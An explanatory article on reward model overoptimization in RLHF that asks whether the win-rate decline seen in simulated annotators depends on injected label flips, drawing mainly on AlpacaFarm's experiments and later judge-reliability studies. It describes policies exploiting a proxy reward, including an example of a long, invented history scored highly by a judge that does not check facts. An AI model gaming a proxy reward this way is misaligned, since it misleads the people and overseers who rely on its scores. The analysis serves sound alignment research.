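# Does reward model overoptimization in simulation depend on injected label noise?

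## What is overoptimization, and why do researchers simulate the annotators?

Reward model overoptimization is a failure in training language models. Developers want a language model to give responses that people like, but they cannot ask a person about every response. They instead train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgments, and then tune the language model to score well on those predictions. This works up to a point, after which the responses get worse while the predicted score keeps climbing. The effect is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

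The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarize Reddit posts. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), extended it to many kinds of instructions. In both cases the researchers began with a language model they had already fine-tuned on good examples. This model is the starting policy, where "policy" means the model that produces the responses.

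### From preference pairs to a proxy reward model

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 of these pairs.

A label holds only a choice, and training needs a score. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward R and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write it with a noise scale β:

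P(annotator prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β))

With β = 1, annotators split 50–50 between two responses with equal rewards. They prefer a response whose reward is 1 higher 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher 95% of the time. A larger β makes the labels less sensitive to the difference in reward. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect the labels, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

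The proxy reward model is typically a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. Researchers train it by minimizing the pairwise logistic loss, which for a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is 0.13 if the proxy scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training therefore corrects the proxy strongly when it confidently disagrees with a label, whether or not the label is correct.

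### Two ways to optimize against the proxy

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler method and needs no further training. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them all, and the highest-scoring one is used as the answer. A larger n means more optimization.

To compare amounts of optimization, researchers measure how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence: the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the old one did. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

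KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The expression above comes from ranking all possible responses by proxy score, on a scale u from 0 to 1. A single draw has density 1 everywhere on that scale, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The expression is the average logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, taken over best-of-n picks. For n = 16 it gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. It grows slowly, reaching 5.2 nats at n = 512 and only about 10 at n = 60,000.

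Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, which can be far lower. For example, if a model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), however large n gets. The formula is close to the true divergence for long responses, each of which is very improbable, as long as n is not too large.

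The other method changes the policy itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for tasks such as simulated robot control and Atari games, alternates between two steps. The policy produces a batch of outputs, and an update then makes the better-scoring ones more probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set proportion, for instance 20%, in one round. When researchers apply PPO to language models they usually subtract a penalty from the proxy reward for every bit of drift away from the starting policy:

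training reward = r(x, y) − λ · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy from producing text too different from anything the reward model had seen in training. The InstructGPT paper describes the penalty as a way to mitigate overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to go past it. KL divergence is therefore a good measure for comparing runs of one method, but a poor one for comparing the two methods.

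### A falling reward and a growing gap are different things

Stiennon and colleagues showed overoptimization with real people. They used PPO to train several summarization policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred them less often, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

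The gold reward is the score that an experiment treats as the truth. It may come from people, as here, or from a stand-in. Under the strict definition, which Aouad and colleagues also give, overoptimization is the regime in which raising the proxy reward makes the gold reward fall. Looser descriptions are common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes quality that first stops improving and eventually gets worse, but only the decline meets the strict definition.

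The proxy–gold gap is how far the gold reward falls below what the proxy predicts. A growing gap is different from overoptimization, and mistaking one for the other causes much confusion.

Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus random noise unrelated to the response. The gold reward and the noise each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so selecting for a high proxy reward selects equally for quality and for lucky noise. On average, a response with a proxy reward of 2 has a gold reward of 1, and a response with a proxy reward of 4 has a gold reward of 2. The gap between the two rewards doubles from 1 to 2, but so does the gold reward. Someone who stopped at a proxy reward of 2 because the gap was growing would miss half the improvement in gold reward.

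Now a case where the gold reward does fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) sets up a toy model with three possible responses. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, with probability 0.02, and its quality is only 0.4, but it has a spurious feature that the proxy rewards. The proxy scores come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response narrowly ranks first. Applying best-of-n to these three responses gives the following averages:

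| Responses drawn (n) | Proxy reward of the pick | True quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.403 |

At n = 4 the rare response seldom appears, and selection mostly replaces the mediocre common response with the good one. By n = 64 the rare response appears in 73% of the batches, and selection picks it every time it appears. Between n = 4 and n = 256, the proxy score rises by less than 0.03 while the true quality drops by more than half, so finding the peak requires measuring the gold reward at many levels of optimization.

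### Why not just ask people?

Measuring overoptimization with human annotators costs too much. According to Gao and colleagues, estimating a preference rate accurately takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a curve takes many measurements. Each new proxy size or training set then needs its own curve.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a simulator for RLHF research, reports that crowdworkers' labels for the preference pairs on 10,000 instructions cost $3,000, and that judging a single finished model on 805 test instructions cost $242. At that rate, a modest study of three methods at ten levels of optimization each would need 30 evaluations and about $7,300, without varying the reward model or repeating any runs. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set of Stiennon and colleagues.

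So researchers use a simulated annotator, a model that supplies the preference labels in place of people. There are two common kinds.

One kind of simulated annotator is a prompted language model. Dubois and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other OpenAI models a guideline and some worked examples, then had them pick the better of two responses to an instruction. The simulated labels used for evaluation cost $12 per thousand, compared with $300 for human labels. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project, said a full run of the simulated process took about 24 hours and $200, while collecting human feedback could take weeks and thousands of dollars. The gold reward in this design is a win-rate, the share of test instructions on which the judge picks the policy's response over a fixed reference model's.

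The other kind is a large gold reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, which was trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, set aside a tenth of those for validation, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The gold model is generally much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that real human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and the difference in size imitates that. Researchers still use this design. Aouad and colleagues, for example, had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

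Scoring a sample with the gold model costs almost nothing, so Gao and colleagues could push best-of-n to 60,000 draws. They acknowledge that this design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. The gold model is right by definition, so a policy can exploit only the difference between the proxy and the gold model.

### What "noiseless" means, and what a flip is

When a gold reward model supplies labels without noise, the response with the higher gold score always gets the preference, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 3. This is a little odd because the training loss assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which near-ties should split almost 50–50. Gao and colleagues noted that such labels leave the proxy's scores miscalibrated, so they rescaled the scores after the experiments.

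A prompted language model counts as a noiseless annotator when it uses a single prompt at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and at 0 it always outputs its most probable answer. Its labels are probably still slightly noisier than a gold model's. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators often favoured whichever response came first, so they shuffled the order, and the shuffle could decide the label when the two responses were close in quality.

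Labels can be noiseless in either sense and still be wrong. An annotator that favours long answers regardless of content will make the same systematic error on every repetition.

The experimenter adds random noise on top of the annotator's labels. The simplest form is the uniform label flip, which reverses each label with the same probability. Suppose the annotator has correctly marked response A as the better one in ten pairs, and each label is flipped with probability 25%. On average, 2.5 of the ten labels will now favour B, though the number varies between runs and is zero in about one run in eighteen. The flips don't depend on how hard the pairs are to judge, so a pair in which B is gibberish is as likely to flip as a near-tie. Bradley–Terry noise reverses close pairs more often. With β = 1, it would reverse a pair with a reward difference of 3 about 5% of the time, and one with a difference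 of 0.1 about 48% of the time.

Dubois and colleagues flipped labels by giving each one a 50% chance of being replaced with a coin toss. Half the tosses match the original label, so a quarter of the labels end up reversed. This also halves the cost of labeling, because a toss needs no call to GPT-4. They flipped only the labels that trained the proxy, not those used to judge the finished policies, so any decline in the win-rate reflects the noise's effect on the proxy and the policy rather than a noisier measurement.

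Dubois and colleagues saw the gold reward decline when their annotators' labels included the flips, but not when the labels came from the single GPT-4 prompt. Gao and colleagues saw a decline with deterministic labels and no flips. These results leave open whether the simulated decline depends on the flips.

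## What did AlpacaFarm find with and without label noise?

Dubois and colleagues trained on human labels and simulated labels with the same pipeline and checked whether the win-rate eventually fell. It fell with human labels and with simulated labels when some were flipped. They take this as evidence that a simulator needs label noise to behave like people. The experiments are good evidence that flipping labels can cause a decline in this set-up, but much weaker evidence that noise causes the decline with human labels.

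### Where the labels came from

Every policy in the study started as LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions with example answers to get the starting policy. They then sampled two responses from the starting policy for each of another 10,000 instructions and collected a label for every pair. The proxy reward model is a copy of the starting policy fine-tuned on those labels, so it is about as large as the policy it scores.

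The human labels came from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Out of 34 candidates, the researchers kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. This screening probably removed some noise from the human labels. Workers could mark a preference as slight, and did so for around 18% of the pairs, but the training data doesn't distinguish slight preferences from clear ones.

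The simplest simulated annotator was one GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. The researchers also built a pool of 13 annotators, with five running on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. They differed in their worked examples and output formats, and one of the GPT-4 annotators was told to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. All 13 ran at temperature 1.0, so the same annotator could give different labels to the same pair. The pool was meant to imitate how people disagree with each other. The researchers also flipped a quarter of its labels at random to imitate how people are inconsistent with themselves.

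For the gold reward they compared each policy with Davinci003 on the 805 test instructions. Crowdworkers judged the policies trained on human labels, the GPT-4 prompt judged those trained on GPT-4 labels, and the pool without flips judged those trained on the noisy pool. Leaving the flips out of the judging is harmless. If a policy's win-rate is w, a judge with 25% flips would report

0.75w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.5w

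so a win-rate of 40% would read as 45%, and one of 55% as 52.5%. The order of the policies stays the same and the differences between them halve, which would only make a decline harder to see.

### Where the win-rates fell

The researchers optimized against each proxy using best-of-n sampling, PPO, and expert iteration, which runs best-of-n on new instructions and then fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses. They raised n or the number of PPO steps and plotted the win-rate against the average proxy reward.

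With human labels, the win-rate rose and then fell under PPO and best-of-n. PPO raised it from the starting policy's 44% to a peak of 55% after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step schedule. Best-of-n did best at around n = 16. Expert iteration levelled off without a clear fall, perhaps because it didn't push the proxy reward as high. The noisy pool gave similar results.

With the GPT-4 labels, all three methods kept improving, and best-of-1024 did far better than PPO. With human labels, PPO did better than best-of-n. A researcher who had only the GPT-4 simulator would therefore choose the wrong method and see no reason to stop optimizing. If more optimization always helps in a simulator, the method that wins a comparison there may just be the one that got more compute.

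With the noisy pool, PPO narrowly leads again, with a simulated win-rate of 46.8% against 45.0% for best-of-1024. The reported errors are 1.8 and 1.7 points, about what sampling 805 comparisons would produce on its own, since √(0.25/805) is about 1.8%. If the two evaluations are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a lead of 1.8 could easily be luck. By the same arithmetic, a single drop in win-rate has to be around 5 points before it clearly stands out from the sampling error. A steady decline over several levels of optimization is better evidence than any one drop. The reported errors also don't account for variation between training runs, and a second proxy trained on the same labels might peak at a different level of optimization.

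It is hard to tell from the paper how far best-of-n fell with human labels. The main results list a human win-rate of 50.7% for best-of-1024, and a later table lists 51% for best-of-16. If both entries are right, the win-rate barely changed as n grew 64-fold, and best-of-n had declined very little by n = 1024. The entries may instead be the same measurement listed under two values of n, since the table of response lengths for the human-trained models stops at best-of-128. Either way, the evidence for a decline with human labels comes from the plotted curves, most clearly the one for PPO.

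The PPO runs also differed in the strength of their KL penalty, which the researchers tuned separately to 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. They attribute the difference to the scale of the proxy rewards, which is a reasonable explanation. When flips reverse a quarter of the labels, even a pair with an obvious winner gets the right label only 75% of the time, so the logistic loss pulls the proxy towards a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1. With clean labels, the loss would keep pushing that difference up. A given penalty therefore has more effect against a proxy trained on flipped labels. Because the scales differ, a proxy reward of 1 doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in different arms, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not the positions of their peaks.

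Even where the curves have the same shape, the policies may be failing in different ways. The starting policy's responses averaged 278 characters. With human labels, PPO raised the average to 683 at step 40, but it fell to 624 at step 80 and 496 at step 200, so responses got shorter as the policy went past its peak. With the noisy simulated pool, responses were still getting longer, from an average of 638 characters at step 20 to 863 at step 80. Length preference doesn't obviously explain the difference, since people and simulated annotators prefer longer responses about equally often (62% and 64% of the time). The step counts and penalties also differ, and a few averages can't identify a cause. Still, these averages are a reason to doubt that a simulator that reproduces the human curve also reproduces the failure behind it.

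### Variety among annotators wasn't enough

The noisy pool differs from the single GPT-4 prompt in that it uses many annotators and flips some labels. Dubois and colleagues separated these two changes with an ablation, an experiment that removes components one at a time. They trained proxies on four sets of labels and ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 1,024.

| Training labels | Added flips | Judge | Did the win-rate fall? |
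|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | None | Single GPT-4 prompt | No |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 25% | Single GPT-4 prompt | Apparently, but less strongly |
| Pool of 13 annotators | None | Pool without flips | No |
| Pool of 13 annotators | 25% | Pool without flips | Yes, most strongly |

The third row is the most informative because the pool without flips is already quite inconsistent (one of its labels goes against the majority of three others 26% of the time, compared with 35% for the crowdworkers), yet the win-rate kept rising. Mixing models and prompts and sampling at temperature 1.0 did not produce a decline, but adding the flips did.

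This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it is controlled. Within each half of the table, the judge, the optimization method and the underlying annotator stay the same and only the label flips change, so barring a fluke in training, the flips caused the difference. The result covers only the tested range. Best-of-1024 is only about 5.9 nats from the starting policy by the standard formula, so a curve that is still rising at n = 1,024 could turn down later.

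The ablation doesn't show whether the decline comes from the wrong labels or from having less information. Half of the labels in the noisy arms are random, so the proxy learns from about 5,000 real judgements, compared with 10,000 in the clean arm. The study lacks the natural control, a proxy trained on only 5,000 clean labels. If the win-rate also fell with that proxy, noise would be just one of several ways to get a proxy poor enough to exploit.

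The ablation can show that label flips cause a decline in the simulator, but not that noise causes the decline with human annotators. AlpacaFarm hypothesizes that the strong overoptimization with human labels is partly due to the variability of those labels, which makes the proxy worse. In slides for an October 2023 talk, Dubois and colleagues dropped the hedge and presented noisy human feedback as leading to overoptimization. The same slides describe GPT-4 labels as giving "little to no overfitting", while the paper reports no overoptimization at all. The slides' wording on GPT-4 seems wiser, given the sampling error and the limited range of n.

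### The flip rate was chosen to produce the decline

Dubois and colleagues chose the 25% flip rate from a sweep, not from a measurement of how often people mislabel a pair. They trained proxies on labels with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% flips, ran best-of-n against each, and picked the smallest rate that gave overoptimization. The decline generally got stronger as the flip rate rose.

That last pattern supports a causal effect of flips, since a real effect should usually grow with the flip rate. But the way the researchers chose the rate undercuts a different claim, that the noisy simulator reproduces human behaviour. They saw the win-rate fall with human labels, raised the noise until it also fell in the simulator, and then reported the match. This procedure guaranteed a match as long as any rate in the sweep produced a decline. The match would have been evidence for the claim if they had fixed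 the flip rate beforehand, for example from repeated labels of the same pairs, and then seen the decline.

If human labels behaved like GPT-4 labels with 17.5% flips, the study's sweep implies that a simulator set to that rate would show no decline over the range tested, although human feedback does lead to one. Noise would then be an incomplete explanation at best, and the extra flips in the 25% simulator would be compensating for other problems with human labels. If the right rate is 30%, the noise explanation looks much better. The sweep can't distinguish these cases because it contains no data on people.

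The written account of the sweep also omits which annotator's labels the researchers flipped and how large n became. The choice of annotator affects the total noise at the 25% threshold. If the labels came from the GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0, the flips would account for nearly all of the random noise. The pool's labels already contain a good deal of disagreement, so flipping 25% of them would bring the total noise above 25%.

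One result is less exposed to this circularity, because Dubois and colleagues didn't pick the flip rate to achieve it. They ranked methods and models by win-rate in the noisy simulator and again by win-rate with people, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rankings include some models they only evaluated, such as GPT-4. Among the models they trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94, with one pair out of order. This is an impressive result for a cheap simulator.

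This correlation is little evidence about the effect of the flips, though, because the ranking mostly compares methods near their best settings, which come before any decline. Dubois and colleagues don't give the corresponding correlation for the pool without flips, so a reader can't tell whether the noise helped. Their only comparison is with the GPT-4 simulator, which prefers best-of-1024 over PPO, but that simulator differs from the noisy pool in its annotators as well as its flips.

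The threshold should also depend on the models and the size of the training set. All of these experiments used a 7-billion-parameter proxy, 10,000 pairs and annotators from 2023. It might take more flips to lower the win-rate with a proxy that is better at ignoring inconsistent labels, and fewer with a smaller training set. This sweep therefore doesn't establish the threshold for models from 2025 or 2026.

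### Each policy faced its own kind of judge

The GPT-4 arm used the same prompt to label the training data and to judge the policies, so any systematic error in GPT-4's preferences counts as quality. If GPT-4 favours confident-sounding answers, for instance, the proxy learns to reward them, the policy learns to write them, and GPT-4 gives the policy a higher win-rate. The rising curve shows that a proxy trained on GPT-4's labels still predicts GPT-4's preferences well up to n = 1,024, but not whether people would keep preferring those responses.

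GPT-4 agreed with human labels about 65% of the time, which is close to how often people agreed with each other. GPT-4 and human judgements could therefore often differ, and the 65% figure doesn't separate random disagreement from systematic disagreement. Strong optimization against the proxy could exploit the systematic disagreement, so the win-rate under human judgement might fall even if no one had flipped a label.

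Dubois and colleagues did have people judge two PPO policies trained on simulated labels. They wanted to know whether one can train a model in the simulator and use it directly, with no human labels at all. The human win-rates were:

| Policy | Human win-rate |
|---|---|
| PPO trained on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 with human labels | 51% |
| PPO trained on GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Starting policy | 44% |
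| PPO trained on the noisy pool | 43% |

The GPT-4-trained policy improved on the starting policy by 6 points, and the noisy-pool policy didn't improve. The 7-point difference between the two simulated policies is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably not due to the choice of test instructions, but it comes from only one training run of each policy.

The policy trained on the noisy pool rose from 36.7% to 46.8% by its own judge, and the researchers had picked it as the best PPO model from the simulator, but people saw no gain. One of the paper's sample outputs suggests how this can happen. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting policy credits the German people in a single sentence. The PPO policy trained on the noisy pool writes a long history in which tribes called Tubal and Jabal settled the area around 2300 BC and the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". To a judge that doesn't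 check the facts, this looks like a much more thorough answer. A single example can't explain an average, though, and the human-trained policy also writes at length and gets things wrong.

Dubois and colleagues describe a "faithfulness-performance tradeoff", in which the simulator that better reproduces the decline seen with human feedback trains the worse model. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use. Stanford CRFM's announcement adds that transferring a model directly from simulation to human use "can be brittle" and still falls short of retraining on human labels.

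The recommendation is sensible, but two simulators are weak evidence for a general tradeoff. They differ in both label flips and annotators, and eight of the pool's 13 annotators run on models weaker than GPT-4. People didn't judge a policy trained on the pool without flips, or one trained on GPT-4 labels with flips, so the 7-point difference could come from either change.

The human-trained policy makes it harder to accept noise as the only explanation. The crowdworkers' labels were noisy too, but they produced the best policy in the table, 5 points ahead of the one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels. If the noisy pool matched human labeling, training on it should have helped about as much as training on human labels, but it didn't help at all. Either the pool is noisier than people in a way that matters, or its labels have systematic errors that people don't share, or both.

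These human judgements also come from early in training. The GPT-4-trained policy had taken 30 PPO steps and the noisy-pool policy 40, and the human-trained runs were still near their peak at 40 to 80 steps. The study did not collect human judgements of the GPT-4-trained policies at high optimization, where any decline would show up. Human evaluation of best-of-n at four values of n up to 1,024 would have cost about $970, at the study's price of $242 per evaluation. The absence of a decline in the GPT-4 arm therefore rests only on GPT-4's ratings of policies trained on its own preferences.

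## How noisy are human labels, and does a 25% flip rate match them?

Crowdworkers often disagree, and by AlpacaFarm's own measurements, the total error rate of its crowdworkers' labels is close to 25%. Flipping 25% of a simulator's labels is therefore a reasonable way to imitate them if the labels have little noise to begin with. It adds too much noise to the pool of 13 simulated annotators, whose labels were already inconsistent.

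### A disagreement rate is not an error rate

Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators each miss it with probability ε, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

With only two options, one annotator must be right whenever they disagree, so the error rate is lower than the disagreement rate. Solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

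Human annotators usually agree on 60–75% of preference pairs. By this formula, 60% agreement implies an error rate of about 28%, and 75% agreement implies about 15%. An error rate of 25% implies 62.5% agreement, near the low end of that range.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) give an older and higher figure in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, where they estimate that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. They count a label as noisy if it disagrees with a reference, such as an expert's label, and they took the rates from earlier work, which found 19–37% for people on MT-Bench (a set of chat questions) and 21–37% for reward models on several datasets. Reading these as error rates assumes that the reference is always right. If the MT-Bench figures instead measure disagreement between two equally fallible people, they imply error rates of 11–25%.

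The conversion can also underestimate the error rate. It assumes that all pairs are equally hard, so 70% agreement implies an error rate of 18%. But 70% agreement could also come from a dataset where everyone agrees on 40% of the pairs and the other 60% are toss-ups. Half the labels on the toss-ups, or 30% of all labels, would then be wrong, whichever answers count as correct. Shared mistakes can also make the estimate too low, since two people who believe the same confidently stated falsehood agree with each other.

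Some disagreement between labelers comes from different preferences rather than error. If one person wants a short answer and another wants detail, both of their labels are correct. But a proxy that gives each response a single score can match only one of those labels, so the other counts as an error.

### AlpacaFarm's simulator was noisier than its crowdworkers

Dubois and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing one label with the majority of three other labels for the same pair. They call the rate of mismatches the annotator's "variance". This also needs converting, because a majority of three is sometimes wrong too. The majority is right if at least two of its three labels are right, which has probability

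m = (1 − ε)²(1 + 2ε)

The single label contradicts the majority if exactly one of the two is wrong:

variance = (1 − ε)(1 − m) + εm

With ε = 20%, for example, the majority is right 90% of the time and the variance is 0.26. For a simulated annotator, "right" means the verdict it gives most often, whether or not people agree with it.

| Annotator | Variance in the paper | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|
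| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% |
| Pool of 13, no flips | 0.26 | 20% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 27% |
| Pool of 13, 25% flips | 0.43 | 35% |

Dubois and colleagues don't report the last column. It is calculated from the formula, which assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Flipping a quarter of the labels from an annotator with a 20% error rate should give an error rate of 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%, which matches the last row.

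The flips raised the pool's figure from 0.26 to 0.43, moving it from 0.09 below the human 0.35 to 0.08 above it. The paper describes both pool figures as close to the human one, but the flips replaced one mismatch with another of about the same size. On a typical pair, 73% of crowdworkers' labels would favour the better response, compared with only 65% of the noisy pool's. This may partly explain why PPO on the noisy pool's labels produced no gain that people could see.

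The flip rate needed to match the crowdworkers depends on which annotator supplies the labels. Flipping a share f of labels with error rate ε raises the error rate to ε + f(1 − 2ε). Reaching the crowdworkers' 27% requires flipping about 12% of the pool's labels, or about 22% of the single GPT-4 prompt's.

This matters for AlpacaFarm's sweep over flip rates, because the researchers may have flipped either annotator's labels there. The two possibilities lead to opposite conclusions:

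| If the sweep flipped labels from | Total error at 17.5% flips (no decline) | Total error at 25% flips (decline) | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool of 13 | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| The single GPT-4 prompt | 23% | 29% | 27% |

If the sweep used the pool, labels noisier than the crowdworkers' produced no decline in the simulator. Random noise at the human level would then be too weak to explain the decline with human labels, at least for best-of-n with that proxy and that many pairs. If the sweep used the GPT-4 prompt, the crowdworkers' rate falls between the two tested rates, and noise could still explain the whole decline.

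The result for the pool doesn't depend much on the assumption of equal difficulty. At the opposite extreme, every pair is either labeled at random or always labeled the same way by an annotator. The pool would then need about 15% flips to match the human variance, which is still below 17.5%, and GPT-4 would need about 24%. The real pairs are probably somewhere in between. Some differed only in punctuation, and labels for those are close to random.

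Measurement error is a bigger worry. A 17.5% flip rate would give the pool a variance of about 0.39, so the conclusion would change if the true human figure were 0.39 rather than 0.35. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, and it lists the human figure as 0.34 in one place.

The human variance also comes from comparing different workers, so it includes both disagreement between people and each person's inconsistency. The flips represent only that inconsistency, which the study didn't measure separately.

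A flip rate of 25% is easier to defend when the gold reward model is noiseless, because the flips are then the only random noise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses the rate this way, so its total noise is close to the crowdworkers' 27%.

### Estimates for other datasets vary too much to pick a rate

AlpacaFarm's human labels come from one group of 16 crowdworkers, and other datasets could be much cleaner or noisier. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that contradict a trained model's predictions.

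| Dataset | Labels from | Share flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The method more likely measures how predictable a label is than how often people err. Human labels appear at both ends of this list, and it seems implausible that one group of people errs 4% of the time and another 48%. An error rate of 48% would also make the SHP labels almost worthless, but other researchers have trained usable reward models on them.

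Pan and colleagues use pointwise reward models, which score each response without the alternative. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, twice the roughly 161,000 comparisons in its training set. This suggests that they split each comparison into one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. A decent response can then be labeled "rejected" because it lost to a better one, and a poor response "chosen" because it beat a worse one. A model that scores each response alone will often contradict such labels even when the annotator made no mistake.

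The low figures could understate label noise. If annotators consistently reward long answers, a model trained on their labels learns to do the same, so Cleanlab is unlikely to flag the resulting errors. An estimate of 4% therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the labels are right. The table is decent evidence that datasets differ, but it shouldn't be used to set a flip rate.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026 are fairly repeatable

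Language-model judges newer than AlpacaFarm's 2023 simulated annotators usually repeat their verdicts at temperature 0, so they add little random noise of their own. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026. Sixteen of them judged the same items several times. Their average test–retest reliability, where 1 means perfect repetition, was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set whose answers are objectively right or wrong.

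LLM judges can give different verdicts on the same comparison even at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons through one cloud platform. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on the Arena-Hard benchmark and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a successor to AlpacaFarm's evaluation. Across judges, flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects the serving hardware and software, where small rounding differences can change an output, but didn't isolate the cause.

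These benchmarks mostly compare responses from different models, and many of those comparisons are easy. AlpacaFarm's pairs come from one model sampled twice, so they are probably closer in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, deliberately chose closely matched responses. Two small OpenAI judges labelled 29 pairs 50 times each at temperature 1, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's usual one. This figure is rough because there were so few pairs, but it is a useful upper estimate for a judge on hard comparisons.

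By the earlier formula, a judge with 5% random error would need about 24% flips to match AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, and one with 13.6% would need about 18%. So a flip rate near 25% is defensible for a simulator that uses one modern judge to imitate crowdworkers like those of 2023. It would be too high for imitating careful experts, who presumably make fewer random errors.

A judge can give repeatable verdicts that are still wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.99 but one of the strongest position biases in the study. When each pair appeared in both orders, it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same combination in a milder form. All 21 judges agreed with human labels on 79–85% of MT-Bench pairs, excluding those that people called ties, so even the most repeatable judges differed from people on a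 sizeable share of pairs.

AlpacaFarm shuffled the order of the two responses, which turns position bias into random noise on close pairs. Across the 16 judges in the repeated tests, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in models that normally use it before answering, which may have affected these results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges' scores for single answers with their pairwise verdicts and found that, on the easier questions, the two generally matched less often when the judges gave no explanation.

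### The same rate can hide very different errors

Uniform flips and Bradley–Terry noise can produce the same overall error rate with very different patterns. Gao, Alon and Metzler set up both kinds with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model. To reach 25% wrong labels on pairs of Reddit summaries, they needed a Bradley–Terry noise scale of 1.25. The chance of a wrong label is then:

| Difference in gold reward | Uniform flips | Bradley–Terry noise |
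|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 48% |
| 1 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 25% | 8% |
| 5 | 25% | 2% |

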